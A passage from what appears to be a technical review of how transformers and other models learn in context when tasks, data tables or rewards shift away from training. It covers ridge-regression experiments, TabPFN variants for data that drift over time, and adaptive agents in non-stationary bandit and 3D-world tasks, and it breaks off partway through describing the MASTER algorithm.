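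ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X contains the inputs so far, y the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. This is least squares with an extra term that pulls the coefficients towards zero while examples are few. The training rules do not appear in it at all.

A case with one coefficient shows the difference. Suppose training included only the slopes 1 and −1, and the new rule has a slope of 0.5. Suppose also that the noise variance is 0.25 and every example happens to be x = 1, y = 0.5.

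| Examples seen | Memorising estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

More evidence only makes the memorising predictor more certain of the wrong rule.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the memorising predictor, doing as well as possible on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues located a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000) by training on more sequences per task without adding tasks. The extra sequences made the transformer more like the memorising predictor below the threshold and more like ridge regression above it.

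Even with so many training rules, there seem to have been gaps between them. At that point, the memorising predictor was still far worse than ridge regression on new rules, while the transformer was about as good as ridge regression. The threshold also only doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, whereas the number of rules needed to fill the space grows exponentially.

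### Why solving new tasks can mean departing from Bayes

The memorising predictor is the Bayesian mixture for the training distribution, so no predictor has a lower expected training loss. It assigns zero probability to every rule not on the training list, and no amount of evidence can raise that probability. A network that solves new rules must therefore have a higher training loss than the best possible one. Raventós and colleagues observed networks doing this, which is why they call the behaviour non-Bayesian.

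Whether a predictor counts as the Bayesian mixture depends on the choice of prior. Ridge regression is the Bayesian mixture for the full normal distribution from which the researchers drew the list of training tasks. For the coin-predicting networks, the best predictor for training was also the best for new coins, because each training sequence had newly drawn biases. When the list of tasks is finite, step 4 works only if training stops short of its optimum in a way that helps on new tasks.

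A transformer could handle some new regression tasks by blurring its memory of the training tasks, without learning a fully general method. Raventós and colleagues tested this idea with a predictor that also considers tasks close to the memorised ones, and they chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better on new tasks than this predictor.

### Kinds of function outside the training mixture

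*Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) varied the kind of function instead of the number of rules. One of its transformers trained on an equal mixture of dense linear rules, with 20 non-zero coefficients, and sparse ones, with only two. It learned new rules of either type about as well as networks trained only on that type, so having to infer the type barely reduced its accuracy. A network trained only on sparse rules did badly on dense ones, and vice versa.

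The researchers then trained a network on straight lines and waves, and tested it on weighted sums of the two. It predicted well when one part dominated the sum. When both parts contributed substantially, its predictions were erratic and matched neither the examples nor any obvious compromise. By contrast, a network trained only on lines predicted something close to the line of best fit.

Rare tasks also caused failures. The waves in training had an average frequency of 1, and at most about 100 of the billion training sequences had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The network handled moderately unusual frequencies but failed on extreme ones, even though these were within the support of the training distribution, meaning the set of tasks that training could have produced, however rarely. A Bayesian predictor with the training distribution as its prior would identify such a wave given enough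 examples.

### Training on part of a sphere

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found the opposite case, where transformers succeeded outside the support. They used linear rules with ten coefficients and fixed the length of each coefficient vector at 1, so each rule is a direction, or a point on the unit sphere in ten dimensions.

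The training rules all came from a cap on the sphere, made up of every direction within an angle φ of a chosen pole. The cap is half the sphere at φ = 90° and the whole sphere at 180°. Each of 12 transformers trained with a different φ, from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. Each sequence had 50 examples. The test rules came from narrow bands at increasing distances from the pole, ending at the opposite pole.

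When φ was below about 120°, the networks did well inside the cap and worse outside it. From about 120° upwards, the error was low and roughly the same in every band, including those entirely left out of training. Adding noise with a variance of 0.25 raised the transition to about 135°.

Training at these angles covers more of the possible rules than the angles suggest. In ten dimensions most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a cap of 120° contains about 94% of all directions, and one of 135° more than 99%. A network trained on half of all possible rules still did not learn the other half properly. However, the transition stayed near 120° even with three coefficients, where the cap covers only 75% of the sphere, so the proportion of rules in training cannot fully explain the transition.

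The Bayesian mixture for a cap gives no weight to rules outside the cap, so after many examples of an outside rule, its estimate settles on the nearest rule inside. For a rule at the opposite pole and a cap of 120°, the nearest rule is 60° away, which gives an expected squared error of 2 − 2cos 60° = 1, the same as always answering zero. The transformer's low error there is clear evidence that it had learned something more general. Goddard and colleagues also report that networks trained on caps of 45° or more beat the Bayesian mixture at the opposite pole, but this is weaker evidence, because the Bayesian error for a cap of 45° is about 3.4 and a network could beat that by always answering zero.

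Specialising also has an advantage when there are only a few examples. The networks trained on narrow caps were then more accurate inside their caps than ordinary least squares, because they needed less evidence to find the rule. The general networks performed much like least squares and so lacked this advantage, a difference that is another case of the trade-off between bias and variance.

### Number of tasks and variety of tasks

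In these first experiments, every sequence had a new rule from the cap, so an unlimited supply of similar tasks did not make up for a narrow range. Goddard and colleagues then varied both quantities, training 480 networks on between 4 and 2,048 rules from caps of different widths. They found three outcomes:

- With too few rules, the network failed on new rules even inside the cap.
- With many rules from a narrow cap, it solved new rules inside the cap but not outside.
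- With many rules from a wide cap, it solved new rules everywhere.

The network had to train on more rules from a wide cap than from a narrow one before it could solve new rules inside the cap, presumably because the same number of rules is spread more thinly over a wide cap. The general solution appeared at the same angle whether the network had two, three or ten layers.

The transition also occurred outside linear regression, at about 135° when the network sorted inputs into two classes. In another test, each rule was a small neural network with 12 weights. Drawing the weights of its two layers from separate spheres again gave a transition at about 135°, while drawing all 12 from one sphere gave one at about 60°. The 60° result is less impressive than it looks, because the main comparison covered only test angles below 90° and rules near the pole were unusually similar to one another.

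### Directions that training never used

Even a narrow cap contains rules that use all ten inputs. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the training rules never use some inputs, in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*. In a simplified version of their set-up, there are 20 inputs, and each training rule uses either inputs 1 to 5 or inputs 6 to 10. A rule that combines both groups has zero probability in training.

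They proved that a single layer of linear attention nevertheless learns such combined rules, with an error that falls to the level of the noise as the prompts grow longer. If the test rules tilt by an angle θ towards inputs that training never used, the error approaches

q sin²θ + σ²,

where q is the number of directions that the training rules cover together, here ten. Without noise, a tilt of 30° gives an error of 2.5, and a tilt of 90° gives 10, which is the error from always answering zero. Further examples do not help, because the network has learned to ignore those inputs. A small GPT-2 model behaved in the same way in their tests.

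If this account were complete, Goddard's networks should have succeeded with any cap, since even a 15° cap covers all ten directions. They needed 120°, so covering every direction seems necessary but not sufficient for an ordinary transformer. One likely reason is that Kwon's training data contained each rule and its exact opposite equally often, whereas a narrow cap contains no opposites. A full transformer can learn to rely on the absence of opposites, while one layer of linear attention is too simple to make much use of it.

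Kwon and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on multiples of three fixed cosine curves, one curve per sequence, and it could then learn sums of the three. The difference from the failure on sums of lines and waves may be that a single procedure, regression with three coefficients, fits all the cosine training tasks and their sums. The waves in the earlier experiment varied in frequency, so the network had to find the frequency first, and nothing in training rewarded a method that handled a line and a wave together.

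In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived the exact error of linear attention when training and test rules have different distributions. They found that more variety in training can lower or raise the test error, depending on how well the two distributions match.

### When training favours memorising

A network that can either memorise or generalise may change from one to the other during training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the change as a competition between accuracy and simplicity. They treat the network's prediction as a blend of the memorising and generalising predictors. The log odds in favour of memorising are

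η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC,

where N is the number of training steps and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training data. ΔC is its extra complexity, which the researchers estimate from how far a computer can compress each predictor's code and data. The share of the memorising predictor in the blend is 1/(1 + e^(−η)).

Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. Ridge regression is simple because it stores no rules. As training continues, the first term grows and the network shifts towards memorising. Adding tasks delays the shift in two ways, since a longer list is more complex to store and offers a smaller gain in accuracy. Setting η to zero gives the time of the shift:

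N* = (ΔC / γΔL)^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, for example, doubling ΔC and halving ΔL would multiply this time by 16.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three numbers (α, γ and an exponent inside ΔC) to each set of 11 training runs, and the formula predicted the transformers' outputs very closely. For linear regression, it explained 97% of the variance on average. They fitted and checked it on sequences from the training tasks, so its accuracy on new tasks is less certain.

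The formula explains why networks trained on a moderate number of tasks, such as 64, first became good at new tasks and later lost the ability, while their training loss kept improving. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a similar decline in a classification task, where the network ended with a hybrid of memorising and using the context. Two theoretical models from late 2026 reproduce parts of the pattern. The model in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) learns the in-context solution first if the training text has enough topics, and keeps it longer as the number of topics grows. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the test loss rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

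Researchers disagree about whether training on enough tasks can prevent the loss permanently. Raventós and colleagues held that above the threshold, longer training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that such networks approach ridge regression and the memorising predictor at the same time, but approach the memorising predictor faster, so they expect the networks to memorise eventually. But the examples they highlight had 256 and 512 tasks. Raventós and colleagues trained a small transformer for two million steps and saw no reversal above its threshold of about 3,000 tasks. If a reversal does happen with that many tasks, it may take longer than anyone would train.

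### Model size

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task they used a random formula to mix the pixels and shuffled the labels, so that a "3" might count as class 7. The network saw labelled images one after another and had to classify the next.

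When trained on few tasks, the network memorised them and did not improve when given more examples. With more training tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task they came from. It learned new tasks from their examples only when it was large enough and had been trained on at least 8,192 tasks. Some runs with very many tasks made no progress within 50,000 steps, although larger training batches helped.

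Size had a different effect in the regression studies. Raventós and colleagues found that enlarging a small transformer raised the number of tasks it needed before it generalised, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more. These findings are compatible because a network needs some minimum capacity to carry out a learning procedure, but capacity beyond that makes it easier to store a long list of tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) likewise found that capacity and the number of tasks together determine whether a network memorises or generalises.

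Kirsch and colleagues found that the size of the memory a network can use while reading a sequence mattered more than its number of weights. Different designs with similar amounts of memory learned about equally well. Transformers have an advantage because their memory grows with the sequence.

### Four kinds of shift

Claims that in-context learning does or does not work "out of distribution" often concern different changes.

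| What differs from training | Example | Usual finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Same rules, but inputs from another range | Failure, unless training inputs were varied or the shift is mild |
| Tasks of a known kind | Linear rules with new coefficients | Success, given enough tasks of enough variety |
| Kinds of task | A line plus a wave | Failure, unless one procedure fits the old and new kinds |
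| Length | More examples than in any training sequence | Failure for standard transformers |

The evidence on new inputs is the most mixed. Goddard and colleagues cite experiments by Ahuja and Lopez-Paz in which transformers failed when the distribution of inputs changed, and suggest that the training inputs were too similar. In their own test, they drew training inputs from a cap and rules from the whole sphere. The networks handled inputs from outside the cap once the cap reached about 105°, although the transition was less clear than for rules.

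Theory supports the idea that transformers can handle milder shifts. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly, trained on normally distributed inputs, can also learn from inputs with other log-concave distributions. This family includes uniform and exponential distributions but none with heavy tails.

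Kirsch and colleagues changed both the images and the task between training and testing. After training on digits, their transformer classified pictures of clothing with 62% accuracy after 99 examples, compared with 51% for a network that updated its weights by gradient descent after each example. Its accuracy was only 19% on colour photographs of objects and 15% on house numbers, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy on the object photographs rose to about 45% when a network already trained on other photographs first converted them into features.

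The clearest evidence on longer sequences comes from the coin-predicting transformer, which did poorly beyond the 256 flips of its training sequences. The transformers that Goddard and Kirsch used would probably have the same difficulty, because they learn a separate set of numbers to mark each position, and training on 50 examples never adjusts the numbers for the 51st. The linear attention that Kwon and colleagues analysed has no position markers and simply averages over the examples, so their proof can let the test prompt grow without limit. A standard transformer that follows a continuing stream of data will eventually exceed its training length unless someone drops the oldest observations. Dropping them amounts to using a sliding window, and someone must again choose its length.

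## Tables of data that change over time

In most of the regression experiments, a computer generated both the training and test rules. Tables of real records, such as loans, patients or electricity prices, contain changes that no experimenter programmed. Some models train entirely on simulated tables and make predictions on real ones. Their designers write the task distribution by hand, and in one case it includes how the data change over time.

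### Prior-fitted networks and TabPFN

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced prior-fitted networks, which are transformers that learn to imitate Bayesian inference. The designer supplies a prior in the form of a program that generates data sets. At each training step, the program draws a random process φ and generates a table from it. The network sees some rows with their labels (the values to predict) and has to predict the labels of the other rows. As with the coins, the best possible predictor is the Bayesian mixture:

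p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ,

where D is the set of labelled rows, x is a new row and y its label. Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a realistic prior, but a trained network can approximate it in a single pass.

TabPFN applies this method to ordinary tables. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) notes that gradient-boosted trees had dominated such data for 20 years. These models add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They have to be trained on every new table, whereas TabPFN keeps its weights fixed and reads the labelled rows as context. The developers' report *TabPFN-3* (2026) says that models like TabPFN have overtaken boosted trees on standard benchmarks of small and medium-sized tables.

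TabPFN's training tables come from structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its causes, plus noise. A program draws the causes and functions at random, then picks some variables as columns and another as the label. *TabClustPFN* (2026) puts the number of training tables at about 130 million. All the rows in a table come from the same unchanging process, so TabPFN isn't trained to handle a process that changes over time, even though it can accept a date as an extra column.

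### A second causal model for the changes

There are two ways to tell such a model about time, according to *StreamTab* (2026): through the input columns, as in the tests that gave TabPFN the dates of policy changes, or through the simulated training tables. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, chose the simulated tables. Their program generates each one as follows:

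1. Draw a causal model, and select a few of its connections to change over time.
2. Draw a second causal model whose input is the time period.
3. For each period, use the second model's output to set the strength of the selected connections.
4. Generate that period's rows from the adjusted first model.

Because one model generates all the changes, several connections can shift together. The network receives labelled rows from earlier periods and predicts the labels of rows from later periods, so it can reach a low loss only by learning to extrapolate.

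Suppose borrowers default when their debt exceeds w times their income, and w was 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 in years 1 to 4. A bank wants to predict whether a borrower who earns $40,000 and owes $12,000 will default in year 6.

| Method | w used for year 6 | Highest safe debt | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average all four years | 0.425 | $17,000 | Repays |
| Use the latest year only | 0.35 | $14,000 | Repays |
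| Continue the trend | 0.25 | $10,000 | Defaults |

No forgetting factor λ could produce the third answer, because a weighted average of past values cannot fall below the lowest of them. Similarly, even with the year as a column, boosted trees can only split between years they have seen, so they treat year 6 like year 4.

In Helli and colleagues' simulation, w would be the strength of a connection, and the second causal model would generate its path over the years. Some of these random paths are nearly straight, while others bend. A network that approximates the Bayesian mixture averages over the paths that fit the first four years, so it should roughly continue the trend but become less certain further ahead. Helli and colleagues saw this behaviour on a simulated problem with three moving clusters of points. Their network correctly moved the boundaries between the clusters over three periods,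 with decreasing confidence, when given data from the four periods before them. Ordinary TabPFN mostly left the boundaries where they were.

### Results on later periods

The benchmark had 18 data sets, eight simulated and ten real. Helli and colleagues compared their network with ordinary TabPFN, three types of boosted trees (CatBoost, XGBoost and LightGBM), and neural-network methods designed for changing data. They pretrained both versions of TabPFN on about 31 million tables, so the difference between the two mainly reflects the simulated changes.

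Each row of the table compares Drift-Resilient TabPFN with the best result from any other method. ROC AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Calibration error is the typical gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, so lower is better.

| Measure on later periods | Simulated data: best other method | Simulated data: Drift-Resilient | Real data: best other method | Real data: Drift-Resilient |
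|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.5% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 73.6% |
| ROC AUC | 0.749 | 0.844 | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Calibration error | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.083 | 0.062 |

The network did much better than ordinary TabPFN on simulated data, but on real data their ROC AUCs were practically the same. The clearer benefit on real data was that its confidence was more reliable. It did slightly worse on new rows from periods it had already seen (0.887 against 0.894 on real data), because it allows for change that has not happened.

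Many of the simulated tests contain steady movement, such as shapes that rotate by the same angle each period. Helli and colleagues had also tuned the prior on separate data sets that included similar movements. They suggest that real changes are weaker on average than simulated ones and harder to extrapolate. Two of the ten real data sets do not test change over time in the usual sense. The "periods" are patients' age bands in the heart disease data and the years the houses were built in the house price data.

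In the same benchmark, boosted trees trained only on the latest period did better on simulated data than those trained on all periods, but worse on real data. CatBoost, for example, had a ROC AUC of 0.684 on simulated data when trained on the latest period alone, and 0.613 when trained on all periods without information about which period each row came from. On real data, the scores were 0.752 for the latest period and 0.794 for all periods. The real tables were small (the heart-disease table had about 300 patients), so discarding old rows apparently increased variance more than it reduced bias.

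When Helli and colleagues removed a special encoding of time from their method, the ROC AUC across all 18 data sets stayed at 0.832, so they credit the improvement to the simulated changes. In another experiment, they blurred the time periods during training to imitate the uncertain dates in real records, which made the predictions worse overall. They did not compare the second causal model with a simpler source of change, such as a random walk, so it is unclear how much the model's complexity contributes.

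### Newer models with a window of recent rows

Continually replacing the rows in a model's context can also let it adapt to change. Lourenço, Gama and Xing (2025), in *In-context Learning of Evolving Data Streams with Tabular Foundational Models*, gave ordinary TabPFN a sliding memory of rows. They reported that, on every benchmark they tried with changing data, it beat ensembles of decision trees that grow as data arrive.

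*Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams* (Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues, including Lourenço, 2026) reports a broader test on five real and four simulated streams. Each method predicted one row at a time and then received the correct label. The table models kept the latest 1,000 labelled rows as context.

| Method | Trained on simulated change? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last label | – | 41.3% |
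| Streaming Random Patches (tree ensemble) | – | 80.3% |
| TabPFN, first version | No | 80.5% |
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | Yes | 83.8% |
| TabICL v2 | No | 86.0% |
| TabFM | No | 86.9% |

Drift-Resilient TabPFN has the same design and size as the first TabPFN, so Verma and colleagues attribute its advantage to pretraining. But newer models pretrained without simulated change did even better, including TabICL v2, which is only slightly larger. Better general training and a window of recent rows helped more than a prior designed for change.

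The Drift-Resilient model's advantage also probably does not come entirely from handling change. It was slightly less accurate than the first TabPFN on the two simulated streams that changed gradually. On the stream with abrupt changes, which switched between three rules every 5,000 rows, it was the most accurate method, at 94.7%, and beat the first TabPFN by 9.4 percentage points. But the window contains rows from the old rule for only the first 1,000 predictions after each switch, about a fifth of the stream. To explain the whole gain, accuracy on those predictions would have to rise by nearly 50 points, which is implausible for a problem with two classes. The model was probably also better at learning the rules when nothing was changing.

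The simplest rule, repeating the last label, predicted whether electricity prices were above or below their recent average with 85.3% accuracy. This was better than two of the specialised streaming methods but below TabFM's 95.0%. The rule was never right on photographs of ten buildings in Venice, because the label always changed from one row to the next. Verma and colleagues did not test boosted trees refitted on the same window of 1,000 rows, so their results do not show how much of the table models' lead over the tree ensembles comes from the window.

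Someone still has to choose the length of the window. After an abrupt change in another simulated stream, TabFM needed about 60 rows to regain 90% of its earlier accuracy with a 50-row window, and about 600 with a 1,000-row window. The longer window gave more accurate boundaries once the rule had settled. Average accuracy around the change was 88.6% with the best single length, 90.7% with an automatic selector, and 92.8% with the best length for each stretch chosen in hindsight. These figures come from one run, but they suggest that using a frozen model with a fixed window does not solve the problem of how quickly to discard old rows.

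For conditions that recur, *Recall or Relearn?* (2026) proposes storing earlier contexts that a frozen model can reuse.

Late labels are harder to deal with. A bank, for example, may not know for months whether a borrower will default. When labels arrived 1,000 rows late, TabFM's average accuracy on four streams fell from 86.9% to 75.9%, although it remained the most accurate method. Drift-Resilient TabPFN is also slow. It took about 600 milliseconds per prediction on a graphics processor, compared with 8.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor for the tree ensemble in the table.

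### Benchmarks that split data by time

Most table benchmarks choose their test rows at random, so a model can train on records from after the events it has to predict. *TabReD* (2024) found 53 existing benchmark data sets that might change over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to train on earlier rows and test on later ones. Its own data sets, from industry and competitions, all allow this split.

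The choice of split can change which methods look good. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports that, in the TabReD comparisons, simple neural networks were fairly robust to a split by time, while methods that look up similar past rows did markedly worse than on shuffled data. Table models may have the same weakness because they also predict from past rows, although they can learn how to use those rows.

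*Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 data sets, some with random splits and others with test rows from a later time or from unfamiliar groups, such as new hospitals. On the time-split data, table models did worse overall than conventional models that the researchers had tuned and combined. However, 57% of the time-split data sets had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others, and table models do poorly on such large tables. Once the researchers accounted for size, the time split itself had no significant effect. (Several of them are affiliated with Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN.)

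A later version has narrowed the gap. According to its developers' report, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), tuned neural networks still lead on the time-split data as a whole, but the new model matches the best methods on tables of up to 100,000 rows.

These results show that table models can predict later periods well, but they provide little evidence about adaptation. In *Beyond IID*, every method received all the earlier rows, and none of the table models had trained on simulated change. Comparing the table models with boosted trees refitted on recent rows of the same data would address Gigerenzer's question more directly.

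### What the simulated changes leave out

In Helli and colleagues' simulation, change depends only on time, but in practice it can also depend on the model's own predictions. For example, when a card company blocks one kind of payment, thieves try another. Helli and colleagues mention this feedback as a reason models fail, but their prior does not include it. Their benchmark also left out new classes, because every class had to appear both before and after the split.

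Simulated tables can also lack simpler patterns. Verma and colleagues trained some small models on simulated changing sequences. On the electricity stream, where consecutive labels are usually the same, one of these models was right only 60% of the time, while repeating the last label was right 85% of the time.

Designers can add more kinds of table to the prior. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) concludes that no single generator is likely to cover the variety of real tables, and describes models that train on real tables as well as generated ones.

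A broader prior still cannot supply information that the labelled rows lack. Suppose that lending conditions improve after year 4, and w rises to 0.40 by year 6. The borrower with $12,000 of debt is now well below the limit of $16,000 and repays. The bank's records for years 1 to 4 are the same as before, so a model that continues the trend still predicts a default, while the rule that uses only the latest year correctly predicts repayment. Training on tables with such reversals would make the model less confident, but the model still could not determine from these records whether the trend will continue or reverse.

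## Agents whose rewards or surroundings change as they act

An agent that chooses between options usually sees only the result of the one it chose, whereas a forecaster sees every coin flip regardless of its prediction. If another option improves in the meantime, the agent has no evidence of this until it tries that option again. Adapting to change therefore requires exploration, which means sometimes choosing an option that looks worse in order to learn about it.

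### An option that fails and recovers

Suppose an agent chooses between two options for 200 rounds. Option B always pays half a point. Option A pays either one point or nothing, with an 80% chance of paying in the first 100 rounds, 20% in the next 50 and 80% again in the last 50. The agent isn't told when these chances change. A is the better option at first, B in the middle and A again at the end. The agent starts with A, knows what B pays, and switches to B only if the average of A's payoffs in its memory falls below half a point.

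If the agent keeps all its past results, A's average is about 0.8 when the bad spell begins. Fifty bad rounds lower it only to 0.6, so the agent never leaves A. During the bad spell it earns 0.2 points per round instead of the 0.5 it would have earned from B, a total loss of 15 points.

If the agent remembers only the last 20 rounds, A's average falls below 0.5 about ten rounds after the change. The agent then switches to B, having lost about 3 points. Twenty rounds later, its memory contains nothing about A. When A recovers, B still yields half a point, so the agent has no reason to try A again. It loses 0.3 points per round for the last 50 rounds, or another 15 points.

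A better agent would remember that A used to be good and test it occasionally. By testing A every tenth round, it would lose only about 1 point over the bad spell. If the agent also knows that A pays 80% of the time in good spells and 20% in bad ones, two wins in a row make the odds that A has recovered 16 times higher. An agent that had forgotten A would have to estimate its value from scratch.

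The losses in this example are the agent's dynamic regret,

dynamic regret = Σ (r*_t − r_t),

where r*_t is the expected reward of the best option in round t, r_t is the expected reward of the agent's choice, and the sum runs over all rounds. The usual benchmark in bandit problems is the best fixed option, as Chen, Lv and Xie (2026) note in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*. Here the best fixed option is A, which would earn 130 points over the 200 rounds. By that standard the agent that keeps everything has no regret at all, because it always chooses A.

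### How old evidence misleads an agent

Run and Ding call these two failures context inertia and over-forgetting. In context inertia, a long history outweighs new evidence, so the agent is slow to change its behaviour even after it observes the new rewards. In over-forgetting, the agent discards information that later becomes useful again.

They call a third failure stale imitation, in which a model copies behaviour that earned high rewards before the change. Models that learn from records of success are particularly at risk. In algorithm distillation, for example, a transformer trains on histories of another learning algorithm improving at a task, and so learns to improve in the same way from its context. If the task never changed in those histories, the transformer may also learn that what worked earlier will keep working.

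Run and Ding propose a test for each failure:

- For stale imitation, put demonstrations that were optimal before the change into the context after it.
- For context inertia, lengthen the old history while keeping the new evidence the same.
- For over-forgetting, bring back an earlier condition and measure how long the agent takes to readjust.

They argue that a claim about an agent's memory needs at least one test where the agent should discard old evidence and one where it should recover that evidence. Otherwise a very simple agent could pass. They also warn against relying on average reward, because an agent that recovers immediately after each change can have the same average as one that fails badly after changes but does better between them.

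### A network that learns faster when rewards are volatile

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) trained a small LSTM to choose between two options whose chances of reward changed. The network's inputs were its previous choice, the reward it received for that choice, and the amount of reward each option could give on the current trial. They trained it for 40,000 episodes of 200 trials using reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase reward. They then kept the weights fixed during the tests.

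Each test episode had a stable half and a volatile half, in either order. In the stable half, one option had a 75% chance of giving a reward and the other had a 25% chance. In the volatile half, the chances were 80% and 20%, and they switched between the options every 25 trials.

The researchers measured adaptation by fitting a recency-weighted average to the network's choices. The average's learning rate is 1 − λ, so a high learning rate means fast forgetting. They fitted this rate to ten trials at a time and found that it was higher in volatile periods than in stable ones, so no single λ describes the network's behaviour. The coin experiments with language models did not compare different rates of change in this way.

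About 37% of the network's units tracked how volatile the rewards were. Suppressing the two units that tracked volatility most closely made the network learn more slowly, which is evidence that it used this information to set its learning rate.

Training had included both stable and volatile periods. In the volatile periods, the better option always gave a reward, and the options swapped roles every five trials on average. The changes in the test were slower and harder to detect, so the network had not simply memorised one pattern of change. But it had practised moving between stability and volatility, which was the main skill the test required.

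The network's behaviour matches an earlier finding about people. In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007) asked 18 volunteers to choose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the more likely colour was correct 80% of the time and switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the volunteers had the volatile phase first.

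In both groups, people gave more weight to new outcomes in the volatile phase. Their average learning rates were close to those of a Bayesian learner that estimates the chance of reward, how often it changes and how stable that rate of change is. The Bayesian learner also predicted people's choices better than a model with a separate learning rate for each person in each phase, even though those 36 rates were fitted to the data.

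People also adjust how heavily they weight recent outcomes to suit how volatile their surroundings are, and the difference can be very large. In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, 47 participants had an average learning rate of 0.68 in a volatile condition and 0.03 in a stable one. These rates correspond to effective windows of about 1.5 and 33 outcomes.

Neither matching experiment required exploration. The chances of the two options always added up to 100%, so an agent that tried one option learned just as much about the other. This removes the difficulty in the example with options A and B, where an agent choosing B learned nothing about A.

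Another simulation by Wang and colleagues did require the network to return to a neglected option. There, an option's chance of paying increased the longer the network left it alone:

p = 1 − (1 − p₀)^(n+1),

where p₀ is the option's baseline chance and n the number of trials since the network last chose it. An option with a baseline of 10% has about a 69% chance of paying after ten trials of neglect. The network learned to divide its choices roughly in proportion to the rewards each option had yielded, as monkeys do in the same task. In this case the agent's own choices caused the changes, but they followed one formula that the network had practised for about 15,000 episodes.

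### The Adaptive Agent

These tasks have only two options. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) tested the same approach on a much larger scale. Its Adaptive Agent (AdA), a transformer-based network with about 350 million weights, acts in a simulated 3D world that it sees through first-person images.

Each task gives the agent a goal and a set of rules about objects. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they come close together, and other objects might appear in their place. Some rules are hidden, so the agent must experiment to discover them, as players must in ARC-AGI-3 benchmark games. A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but the agent keeps its memory and can try again.

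The training pool contained 25 billion tasks, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. The team tested the agent on two sets of new tasks. The first had 1,000 tasks from the same generator, which the team checked were not in the training pool. The second had 30 single-player tasks that people had designed by hand to require different kinds of adaptation. Both sets still used the same kinds of objects and rules as the training tasks.

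The agent scored higher with more trials on more than 80% of the 1,000 generated tasks. The largest gain came from the second trial. Scores kept rising up to 13 trials, although training episodes had at most six. In one hand-designed task, the agent had to discover which objects to combine, and a wrong combination could lead to a dead end. After eight trials, it did almost as well as a version trained further on the test tasks.

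On the 30 hand-designed tasks, the agent improved from trial to trial at least as quickly as human players, especially in the first few trials. The agent had a slight advantage, because the human players reported a lag in the controls.

It failed a few tasks that people could solve. In one, the player had to use one object as a tool to move another, which was extremely rare in training. Even a pool of 25 billion tasks can contain too few examples of something that people find easy, a problem similar to that of the transformer that failed on rare wave frequencies.

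Agents trained on a pool of 200 million tasks scored lower than agents of the same size trained on a pool of 25 billion, and the gap was wider for the larger network. Agents trained on randomly chosen tasks did much worse than agents trained mainly on tasks at the edge of their current ability. Variety alone, as in step 1 of the reply to Gigerenzer, was therefore not enough for good results.

AdA is strong evidence that an agent with fixed weights can learn unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. It is much weaker evidence that such an agent can adapt to change, because the goal and rules stay the same within each episode and the agent's memory is cleared between episodes. Run and Ding point out that an agent may do well on new tasks and still fail when a task changes halfway through, because only such a change leaves outdated evidence in its memory.

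### What a transformer can guarantee

*Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* addresses change within an episode. Its full bound on a suitable transformer's dynamic regret over T rounds is, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

min{√(JT), Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T},

where J is the number of stretches without a change and Δ is the total size of the changes. With three changes in 10,000 rounds, J is 4 and the first expression is 200, or 0.02 per round. The second expression can be smaller when there are many tiny changes.

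The proof shows that a transformer can imitate an existing algorithm called MASTER, which does not need to know in advance how often or how much the rewards will change. MASTER has two main parts:

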